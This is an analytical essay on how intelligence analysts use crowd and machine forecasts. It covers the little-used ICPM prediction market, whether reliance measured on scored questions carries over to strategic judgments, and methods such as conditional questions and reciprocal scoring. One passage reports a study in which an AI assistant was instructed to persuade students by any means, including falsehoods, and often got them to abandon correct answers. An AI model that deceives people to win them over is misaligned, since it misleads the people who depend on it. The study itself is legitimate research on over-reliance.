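Markets and polls treat the same opinion differently. Suppose the forecast stands at 60% when news arrives, and one well-informed participant now believes 85%. In a market, that person may have too few points left to push the price above 64%. In a poll, that person enters 85%, and the project's algorithm can give the entry extra weight. Because the ICPM had only several hundred regular traders, its prices could depend heavily on a few people's points and free time.

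Markets are not always worse, however. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a statistical tie between a prediction market and team-based polls, and finds that small, elite crowds beat larger ones with either method. A market that used an automated scoring rule to set prices was more accurate than one that matched buyers with sellers. The difference was largest on questions with little trading, so a thinly traded market is a poor test of what its traders know.

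The popular story is also wrong about who was compared. The winning poll combined ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, so the result does not compare superforecasters alone with analysts, and it does not compare individuals. The project was also testing several algorithms, and the comparison used the one that performed best. If the researchers identified it only after scoring, some of its lead was luck.

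To tell how much of the difference comes from the forecasters and how much from the method of combining their forecasts, someone would have to collect probabilities from cleared analysts and combine them with the same algorithm. Without that test, the 34.7% figure is a poor guide to how far an analyst should defer to outsiders. If people take it to mean that analysts are individually worse forecasters, analysts may give outside forecasts too much weight, particularly on questions where secret reports help, and managers may hire new forecasters when a better formula for combining the existing staff's forecasts would have helped as much.

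### Why officials left the forecasts unused

One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the ICPM only 10 to 20 times in its decade of operation. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials, ranging from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, with a median of 12 years in government. None knew of any attempt to use ACE's polls in a finished report. The researchers sorted the officials' explanations for this limited use into five groups, and one person's answer could count toward several.

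| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | No office had the job of getting analysts to use the forecasts |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) | Big decisions seldom depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40% |
| Doubts about or ignorance of performance | 12 (48%) | Analysts did not know the market's record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time for a new platform |
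| Distrust of the method | 2 (8%) | People discount a number they cannot trace |

One interviewee who had not used forecasting platforms as an analyst explained, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Another official thought middle managers might fear that numerical forecasts would "create a system of accountability", with a record of everyone's errors.

The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. The differences among the top three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48 for the gap between 60% and 48%). Samotin and colleagues also took the figures mainly from answers to a question about how new forecasting programs could get past the research stage, which was likely to draw answers about budgets and sponsors. When they asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most answers were about how the forecast had been produced, so the 8% figure probably understates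 concern about the method. The researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and analysts without such connections presumably knew even less about the market's record.

An analyst who never opens the prediction market gives its forecasts a weight of 0, so measures of reliance should count non-use. Tournament scores don't reflect non-use, because a forecast earns the same Brier score however many analysts read it. Most laboratory experiments miss it too, because participants receive the advice without having to look for it. An analyst who moves 40% of the way toward each forecast they see, but looks at one for only one judgment in 20, gives the forecasts an average weight of 0.02 across all judgments.

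Whether this non-use counts as under-reliance depends on the reason for it. Analysts who did not know the market's record may have given up accuracy and gained nothing in return. But an analyst explaining a leader's motives might have lost little by ignoring the market's forecast of whether that leader would resign by June. One interviewee complained that the advocates of forecasting concentrated on "asking things that can be measured". If that complaint was right, some analysts sensibly ignored forecasts that were not relevant to their work.

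Citations are also an imperfect record of whether analysts used a forecast. An analyst might change "unlikely" to "roughly even" after seeing a market price, but not cite it. One official said the market's output was hard to cite under the rules for sourcing reports, which would make such omissions more likely. Another analyst might cite a price that had no effect on the text. To measure use, an agency could log when analysts open a forecast and keep the drafts they wrote before and after.

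Most interviewees (60%) favored requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to comply only as a formality. The rule would give researchers a valuable record of the crowd forecast, the analyst's view and the reason for any difference, but it would not show how often analysts would consult the forecast voluntarily.

### What changes when the forecast comes from a machine

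Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles. This is a prediction, because their interviews ended in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. It seems soundest for obstacles that concern probabilities in general. A policymaker who sees no practical difference between 20% and 40% will still see none when a machine supplies the number, and a manager who fears a record of errors has the same reason to avoid a machine that keeps one.

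Other obstacles may have weakened. Interviewees who complained of indifference mostly thought a senior champion could overcome it, and the CIA's director now promotes AI publicly. Some also said the market threatened the hierarchy by treating junior and senior analysts equally, which a machine forecast does not do. Analysts may therefore use AI far more than they used the ICPM. Some may follow it too closely because their superiors expect them to use it. Interviews about a market that analysts ignored could not reveal this problem.

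The ICPM also had forecasts only for the questions its administrators posted, whereas a language model will answer almost anything an analyst asks, in prose ready to go into a report. An analyst who would never cite a 35% chance might adopt a model's paragraph about a government's intentions, and the report would then contain no number showing that reliance.

Imputed probabilities could help to detect whether using AI shifts the judgment an analyst's report conveys. Researchers could save the analyst's drafts from before and after using AI, and ask separate groups of readers what probability each version implies. If readers' answers typically vary by 20 points, detecting a 10-point shift in a single report would take about 63 readers per draft. Few sensitive reports could be shown to that many cleared readers, so a practical study would have to give a few readers many reports and measure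 the average shift.

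## Whether measured reliance carries over to open-ended judgments

An analyst who copies a model's paragraph about a government's intentions into a report is relying on a machine, but nobody can score that decision the way a researcher scores a forecast about sanctions. An agency would like to infer how much analysts rely on the machine for such judgments from their record on resolvable questions. That inference could be only partly right. Suppose analysts give the machine an average weight of 0.2 on sanctions and 0.4 on intentions. If the same people rely on it most in both settings, the agency can use scored questions to find its heaviest users, but it will underestimate how heavily they use it. If the average is 0.2 in both settings but the heavy users are different people, the scored questions give an accurate average for the office but are a poor guide to individual analysts. Analysts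 may also be good at spotting bad advice about sanctions and poor at spotting it about intentions, and comparing average weights would not reveal this.

### The case for carrying over

People seem to bring the same habits to very different tasks. They discount advice whether they are guessing a stranger's weight or forecasting Brexit, and in HFC they gave the machine more weight when it confirmed what they already thought. Overconfidence, a likely cause of discounting, also appears across tasks. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found it among national security officials whether they judged present facts or future events, and whether they answered in numbers or in words. Friedman concludes that short surveys about checkable facts offer "generalizable insights about national security officials' cognitive biases". If overconfidence persists across these tasks, people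 may also give machines too little weight both when forecasting a sanctions decree and when judging a leader's intentions.

Researchers also have a practical reason to want measured reliance to carry over to open-ended judgments. On any question, a researcher can count how often people agree with a machine or switch to its answer, two measures that Raees and Papangelis found in use. But judging whether a switch was wise requires a known answer. This practical need is not evidence that reliance does carry over.

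### The case against

Gregory Treverton, who managed the production of National Intelligence Estimates as vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries in *Risks and Riddles* (Smithsonian magazine, 2007). The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, because an answer existed even when Washington didn't know it. A mystery "cannot be answered; it can only be framed", by working out which factors matter and how they have interacted before. Treverton writes that "measures of effectiveness are elusive" for the mysteries of intelligence.

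Treverton's example is Iraq, where US intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle and got the answer wrong. Treating them as a mystery might have led analysts to ask whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than the United States and was boasting of weapons he didn't have. A machine could help with such a problem by raising a possibility the analyst had missed, but the weight on advice measures that kind of help very badly. Suppose an analyst starts at 90% that the weapons exist, then reads a model's forecast of 85% and an accompanying note that Saddam may be bluffing. The analyst finds the note more persuasive than the forecast and drops to 60%. The weight on advice is 6, which many researchers would cut to 1 or discard.

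Some designers of forecasting tournaments have similar doubts. Karger and colleagues call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Much strategic analysis has both problems.

A skeptic would argue that several conditions change at once when people move from forecasting questions to open-ended judgments. The question has no agreed answer, and the machine supplies an argument as well as, or instead of, a probability. The analyst never receives a Brier score and has to satisfy editors and policymakers, many of whom see little use for probabilities. A habit of reliance that depends on any one of the forecasting conditions could disappear when that condition changes.

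Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries does not cleanly separate forecasting questions from open-ended judgments. By his definition, a mystery has no definitive answer yet because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors. Whether country A will impose sanctions by 30 June is therefore a mystery on 1 June, and it becomes a puzzle at the deadline. Treverton describes the September 11 plot in the same way, as a mystery until the hijackers boarded the planes and a puzzle afterwards. The open-ended question of whether country A's leaders are preparing for a long confrontation is partly a puzzle, since they may already have decided and be hiding it. It is more useful to ask which differences between forecasting questions and open-ended judgments affect reliance, and there is some evidence on each.

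### Professionals and the public

Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses in Canada, Europe and the United States. They estimated the chance that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.56, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

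Overconfidence matters here because people who feel sure tend to resist advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance one level up.

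An official like Friedman's could lose a lot of accuracy by moving too little toward a machine forecast. If the official enters 90% when 57% is justified, the expected Brier score is 0.71, compared with 0.49 for entering 57%. If the official then sees a machine forecast of 57% and moves 14% of the way toward it, as the HFC volunteers did, the expected score falls only to 0.65. Moving halfway lowers it to 0.54.

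So Friedman's results predict that officials will rely too little on machines, for strategic questions as well as scored ones. Friedman surveyed the relevant officials but gave them no advice, so the effect of their overconfidence on their reliance is inferred. They were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though Friedman warns that the forecasting questions may have been harder. Friedman also counts the present intentions of Chinese leaders as a factual matter, but nobody can check those intentions at once, as Friedman could check the answers to the survey's factual questions.

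A bigger difficulty is that the Canadian analysts described earlier, unlike Friedman's officials, were underconfident. The officials gave quick survey answers, which Friedman treats as a measure of intuition, while the Canadians attached probabilities to forecasts in intelligence reports. The people and questions also differed, so the cause is uncertain. But if drafting and review turn overconfidence into caution, a quick experiment may be a poor guide to what analysts do with a machine's advice in a finished report. Analysts might ignore the advice at first and adopt it later, when an editor asks what supports the judgment.

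The habit was also easy to change. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.55, against 0.58 for those who didn't. If a short briefing can change the score, an analyst's reliance in one setting may depend on what they have just been told, so a researcher would need to measure it more than once before treating it as a stable trait.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure responses to advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. These are the results for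 AI advice on the easier images:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The advice was wrong in only about half the trials. In those trials, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, and the researchers' regression gives the same rates. Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the cadets' training. The public sample dates from 2022 and the cadet sample from 2025, so greater familiarity with AI could also have contributed.

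The bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is less informative because it appears to include people who were right from the start and saw the AI agree, so they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and conclude that cadets reject correct advice as often as the public does. But 516 is almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice. Cadets had been right in 77% of practice trials and the public in 52%. If their first answers were about as accurate in the main trials, cadets who began with a wrong answer accepted correct advice about half the time, and the public about a fifth of the time. This rough estimate suggests the cadets may have been better at using good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

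Overall, the cadets changed their answers less than the public did, just as the national security professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues gave forecasting advice less weight than lay people did. Because the cadets were identifying something present and the professionals were predicting events, the similar results are mild evidence that reliance carries over between tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had done both.

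The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Nobody can offer a comparable test record for judgments about intentions. An experiment on aircraft can't show whether analysts trained to look for a test record would give the machine less weight on such questions or would assume that a system with a good record on sanctions deserves the same trust on intentions.

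### Longer horizons

Many strategic judgments concern the next decade or more. Almost nothing is known about how people use machine forecasts over such periods. There is some evidence about how well people forecast without them, and their accuracy affects how much they should rely on a machine.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.068 on the nuclear questions and other forecasters 0.114. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.194 against 0.184), and errors grew with time about two and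 a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

Tetlock and colleagues contrast "Radical Skeptics", who think long-range geopolitical forecasting is futile, with "Moderate Meliorists", who expect some topics to be predictable. The proliferation result favors the Meliorists, while the border result favors the Skeptics. They admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the samples were small.

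The comparison with a very simple machine forecast is the most useful part for studying reliance. The researchers calculated how often the events in each set happened and used that frequency as the forecast for every country. This gave the forecast an advantage, because nobody could have known the frequencies beforehand. Both groups still beat it on borders, and the specialists beat it comfortably on proliferation, so a specialist would have been right to give it little weight.

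The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the opposite result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat either a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Ignoring these simple mechanical forecasts would usually have been a mistake on those questions. Even if an analyst gives machine forecasts the same weight on two sets of questions, that weight may be right for one set and wrong for the other.

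The tournament's organizers also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to believe, but it was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The more accurate forecasters did not lean toward one side, which is a reason for caution about using near-term scores to settle long-term disputes. Skill may still carry over, but nobody can check yet which long-term estimates were accurate. The scores also covered a narrow set of subjects, and several questions depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

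People also make a specific error over long periods that could affect how they respond to a machine. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance in five years therefore becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. If a machine applied the formula, its forecasts would differ more from theirs at longer horizons. For example, an analyst might forecast 20% for 25 years when the machine's forecast is 41%.

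It is unclear whether that would make people rely on the machine more or less. The growing distance might lead them to disregard its forecast, but Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis found algorithm appreciation on questions with longer horizons. That is the only evidence here about reliance itself, and those horizons were far shorter than 25 years.

### When no outcome arrives

Participants in a long tournament can learn which forecasts to trust because they see how questions resolve, whereas an analyst who judges a leader's intentions may never find out which judgments were right.

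Harvey and De Baets thought feedback had shown conflicting effects because people chose a forecast in some studies, while other studies measured how people took advice. To test this, they had people choose between forecasts of a time series. The conflict disappeared, and feedback led people to favor human judgment, as in the earlier choice studies. Showing people each source's accuracy could remove the effect.

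The likely effect on a strategic question therefore depends on whether the analyst is choosing an adviser or revising a judgment. The choice experiments suggest that an analyst choosing between a colleague and a model would favor the model more when outcomes never arrive. The studies of advice taking suggest that an analyst revising a judgment after seeing the model's would adjust it less. HFC measured reliance only by this adjustment, which people's preferences between advisers predict poorly.

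*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

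| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students trusted the assistant that had been right far more than the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference, so students could no longer tell a good assistant from a bad one. Their overall reliance barely changed, however, averaging about 44% across the two assistants with feedback and 43% without it.

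If analysts respond in the same way, a study of scored questions could estimate quite well how much they rely on a machine, on average, when making open-ended judgments, but greatly overstate how well they judge when to rely on it. Participants in a long tournament learn from seeing outcomes, and analysts will not get that feedback on strategic questions. Single-session experiments, such as the one by Logg and colleagues, are a better guide in this respect because everyone finishes before the events happen.

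Jones and colleagues had not expected students to trust the assistant so much at the start. Reliance fell only when students saw that the assistant was wrong. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the helpful one, yet it persuaded them about as often (89% against 90%). An analyst might likewise express doubts about a model in a questionnaire and follow it anyway.

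The researchers point out that people may get no feedback at all on "political matters that are never decisively resolved", which include much of what intelligence analysts judge. The experiment is closely relevant to that lack of feedback, but only loosely relevant to how experts would behave. The participants were undergraduates who knew little about the questions, and the assistant had instructions to persuade them by any means, including falsehoods. An analyst who has followed a country for ten years would catch some errors without help.

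### A number or an argument

HFC showed its machine forecasts as lines on a chart, whereas an analyst who asks a language model about a government's intentions gets several paragraphs of reasoning. Jones and colleagues tested a similar difference by replacing the conversation with a single message that named an answer and gave no reasons. After the message, 17% of students abandoned a correct answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. This suggests that analysts will rely on language models for strategic questions more than experiments with bare numbers indicate. For the students, all the additional reliance was harmful because it led them to give up correct answers.

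Arguments can also help people find a machine's mistakes. In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with displays of the probability the AI gave each possible answer. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
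| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Verbal logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Verbal logic, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On verbal logic, people with the written explanation followed good answers and corrected bad ones more often. On visual puzzles, the explanation seemed to make people worse at correcting bad answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison on visual puzzles is also weaker because the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI models. Each group had only 20 people.

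A question about a leader's intentions is verbal, like a logic problem from a law-school admission test, but only the logic problem contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. A model's paragraph about country A may cite a speech, a budget and a troop movement, and infer a motive from all of them. The analyst can check the citations but not the motive. For judging the motive, the better comparison may be the experiment in which Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then its explanation. The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

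It may therefore matter whether analysts read a model's argument or its sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations in their decisions tended to say they relied on it more, while those who used the evidence tended to say they relied on it less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust apparently led that person to check the evidence, so an agency can't assume that showing sources will make analysts who already trust the model more careful.

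None of these experiments separates prediction from diagnosis. To separate them, a researcher would need to give the same people the same kind of advice on equally difficult questions about what a government is doing now and what it will do next.

### Difficulty, prior opinions and stakes

Strategic questions are usually harder than questions about a price or a decree, and the evidence conflicts on whether people rely on AI more when tasks are harder. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies in which people over-relied on AI more as tasks became harder. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as assignments demanded more complex thinking. In HFC, volunteers gave the machine slightly less weight on difficult questions. These studies measured different things, and a person who finds a question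 hard may accept a short answer from a machine but still want to write an essay on it themselves.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines questions on which people used an AI's suggestions badly. They followed bad suggestions on some questions of taste or interpretation, such as which cartoon caption was funniest. They rejected good suggestions on some questions about long texts, apparently because they had formed a strong opinion while reading. A strategic judgment involves both interpretation and long reading. An analyst new to a country might follow the machine too readily because nothing in the file settles the matter, while a colleague who has read the file for years might dismiss the machine's advice too readily. The average weight they give that advice could look sensible and hide both errors.

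Stakes are the least studied difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether incentives for accuracy make people more careful with bad advice. Access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people less willing to withhold judgment. Incentives did not significantly change either effect, but they reduced the extra confidence people gained from the AI by roughly a quarter. This suggests that over-reliance can persist when accuracy matters to people. But intelligence analysts worry about what their supervisors think and how policymakers react, which may reward caution or agreement as much as accuracy. "I don't know" is also a legitimate conclusion in a strategic assessment. A study that forces everyone to enter a probability will not detect the harm if a model's fluent answer discourages analysts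 from reaching that conclusion.

### Testing the same analysts on both

No published study appears to have measured how much the same analysts rely on machine advice for both resolvable questions and open-ended judgments. Such a study is feasible because a researcher can calculate the weight on advice without learning who was right.

Each analyst could answer 40 resolvable questions and eight open-ended ones over several weeks, with help from the same system. For half of each set, the system would give only a probability, and for the other half it would add a written argument. Without this split, a researcher who found more reliance on questions about intentions couldn't tell whether the subject or the written argument had caused it. Half the analysts would learn the outcome of each resolvable question when it closed, and the rest would learn the outcomes only at the end.

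Researchers could test whether analysts rely on the machine wisely by planting errors in some of its answers. An argument about country A might date a troop movement a year late or attribute a speech to the wrong minister, when the correct information is in the analyst's file. Analysts should move less toward the flawed answers than toward the sound ones, and the difference in the weight they give each measures how well they tell them apart, even when no outcome is known. Planting errors in both forecasts and open-ended judgments would show whether analysts who catch them in forecasts about sanctions also catch them in judgments about intentions. The method can't test whether analysts would notice a mistaken theory of a leader's motives that fits every document in the file, and such errors may be the most serious kind. Researchers would also have to keep the flawed answers out of real reports.

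Some analysts would keep their original probability but borrow the machine's reasoning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* explores measures of how closely a person's text resembles an AI's. These measures could detect such borrowing if the researcher had a draft the analyst wrote before seeing the machine's answer. Without that draft, similar wording might only mean that the analyst and the machine drew on the same sources.

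The main result would be the correlation between each analyst's average weight on the two kinds of question. With only eight open-ended judgments per person, random variation would make it look weaker than it is. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one average × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in an average that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose it is 0.83 for an average over 40 questions and 0.50 for an average over eight, as expected if each answer were equally informative. A true correlation of 0.70 would then appear as 0.45. About 36 analysts would give an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is not zero, but estimating the observed correlation to within 0.15 would take about 110.

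Even if the true correlation were 0.70, analysts' reliance on AI when answering scored questions would explain only about half of the variation in their reliance on it when making open-ended judgments. An agency could use reliance on the scored questions to decide which analysts to train first, but it would be unwise to certify any one analyst's use of AI that way.

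## Ways to bring resolvable questions closer to strategic judgments

How far analysts rely on machine forecasts for scored questions may not show how far they would rely on them for strategic judgments, so researchers can try to write questions closer to those judgments. The government programs did little of this. According to *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle, "at the expense of policy relevance". Question clusters and conditional questions tie a strategic judgment to events that will resolve. Researchers can also try to assess judgments without an outcome, by using reciprocal scoring or grading written reasons.

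### Clusters of short-run questions

Tournament organisers can ask whether, by 31 December, country A will extend conscription, sign a ten-year arms contract or move its reserves out of foreign banks, instead of asking whether it is preparing for a long confrontation with country B. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who recommend clusters of such questions as "early, forecastable indications" of which imagined future is arriving. Scenario planners describe the possible futures, and forecasters then estimate how likely the events in the questions are.

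Choosing the questions is difficult. McCaslin and colleagues started by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that would shift that number substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters forecast each event and estimated the chance of extinction if the event happened and if it didn't. A question's value is how much a forecaster can expect the answer to change their estimate, so a question about an event that would change it greatly but will almost certainly never happen has little value.

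The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on public platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Even their best question had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. It was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective. Those events would be close to a smaller version of the disaster itself and would give little warning of it.

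In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues point out that short-run events help only if they are real precursors of the long-run outcome. In a cluster, which events count as precursors depends on the opinions of whoever rates the questions. The superforecasters in the interview study valued questions about concrete harms, while the experts preferred questions about AI's abilities and whether developers had made it safe. Likewise, an analyst who thinks country A's leaders mainly fear economic collapse would build a different cluster from a colleague who thinks they mainly fear invasion.

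Differences in which events matter to people can be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains that comparing which events matter to two people shows where their models of the world differ. Each can then try their own probabilities in the other's model.

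Clusters also take a lot of work to write. One indicator, about AI systems taking away people's rights, needed five alternative thresholds, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could draft or filter the questions. That would save labor, but it would add a kind of reliance that the weight on advice doesn't measure, because even an analyst who resists every machine forecast may be looking only at events a machine chose.

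### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely Y is if X happens. A paired question usually covers the case where X doesn't happen. Once the outcome of X is known, the organizers keep the forecast that applies and discard the other. If each X has a 10% chance, a researcher who needs 90 scored forecasts for the case where X happens must write about 900 questions. Y also has to resolve before a forecast can be scored. McCaslin and colleagues posted four pairs on Metaculus that link an indicator to AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, so forecasters could wait decades for a score.

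The writer Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund trades when the condition fails. AI systems can answer hundreds of these questions cheaply, but perhaps not well. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. An analyst who trusted those systems on conditional questions because of their record on ordinary ones would have relied on them too much.

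The answers are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe masks save lives. Similarly, sanctions may be more likely if country B expels country A's ambassador, only because both happen in a crisis.

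That is no problem for an analyst looking for signs of a crisis, but it is a serious one for a minister deciding whether to expel the ambassador. To address it, Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters to suppose that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same, then comparing the answer with their forecast without the policy. The minister would want to know that difference, but no event can settle it, because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

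### An illustration: reliance on a judgment that never resolves

Conditional probabilities also offer a way to measure reliance on a strategic judgment directly. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let S be the judgment that country A is preparing for a long confrontation, and let the indicator be an extension of conscription by 31 December. An analyst puts S at 20%. The analyst thinks an extension is 60% likely if S is true and 30% likely if it is false, which makes it 36% likely overall (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3). Bayes' rule gives what the analyst should think about S once the indicator resolves:

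- If country A extends conscription, S rises to 0.12 / 0.36 = 33.3%.
- If it does not, S falls to 0.08 / 0.64 = 12.5%.

A machine now puts the chance of an extension at 60%. If the analyst fully accepts this forecast and keeps the same view of how conscription relates to S, the new probability of S is:

0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.25

The researcher can then calculate the weight on advice using 25% in place of the machine forecast. An analyst who moves from 20% to 22% has moved two of the five percentage points, which gives a weight of 0.4. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether S is true.

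It helps to ask for a revised forecast of the indicator too.

| Revised chance of an extension | Revised chance of S | What the analyst did |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | Accepted the forecast and its implication for S |
| 48% | 22.5% | Went halfway on both |
| 60% | 20% | Accepted the forecast but not its implication |
| 60% | 35% | Changed their mind about S for some other reason |

An agency that scored only the conscription question would conclude that the analyst in the third row relied completely on the machine, even though the analyst's strategic judgment hadn't changed. In the last row, 35% is higher than the analyst's estimate should be even if an extension were certain, so either a written argument or fresh news must have influenced the analyst, or the analyst made a mistake.

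Five points is a small gap, so rounding could easily distort the weight. A more informative indicator, which the analyst thinks is 90% likely if S is true and 10% likely if not, would widen the gap. Accepting the same machine forecast would then raise the probability of S from 20% to about 43%. Using several indicators can also help. With five as informative as conscription, the probability of S would rise to 89% if all five events happened and fall to 1.5% if none did. This assumes that the five events are independent once we know whether S is true, which would not hold if they all resulted from one decision in the defense ministry.

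The more basic limit is that the conditional probabilities are the analyst's own and may be wrong. A colleague could also start at 20% for S and 36% for an extension, but think an extension is 40% likely if S is true and 35% likely if it is false. Fully accepting the forecast would then raise S only to 20.8%. Another colleague might expect leaders who are bracing for a long confrontation to avoid unpopular measures, and so think an extension is 30% likely if S is true and 37.5% likely if it is false. Fully accepting the forecast should then lower S to 18.8%. All three would get a weight of 1 for following their own numbers, even though they draw different conclusions from the same forecast and at most one of them has the relationship right.

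The calculation also assumes that the machine's forecast is relevant to S only through conscription. If the model forecast 60% because a low birth rate has left the army short of recruits, the analyst has little reason to change S. If it forecast 60% because of signs of war planning, the analyst should probably change S by more than five points. A person who reads the model's reasons and leaves S at 20% may therefore be using the forecast well, even though the recorded weight is 0.

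A researcher should collect the conditional probabilities before showing the machine's forecast, so that the analyst cannot adjust them afterwards to justify ignoring it. In January, the researcher can ask about S again, and unless other news has arrived, the analyst's probability should be 33.3% or 12.5%. People may not update as they said they would, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this in their own study when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

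### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' method scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to use. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent groups and rewards each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the others to research a question carefully and answer honestly does best by doing the same, since careful people with the same evidence should reach similar answers.

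Less careful people can agree too. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring*, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all enter zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modeling, and expects it to lead to one answer, only 500 million is stable.

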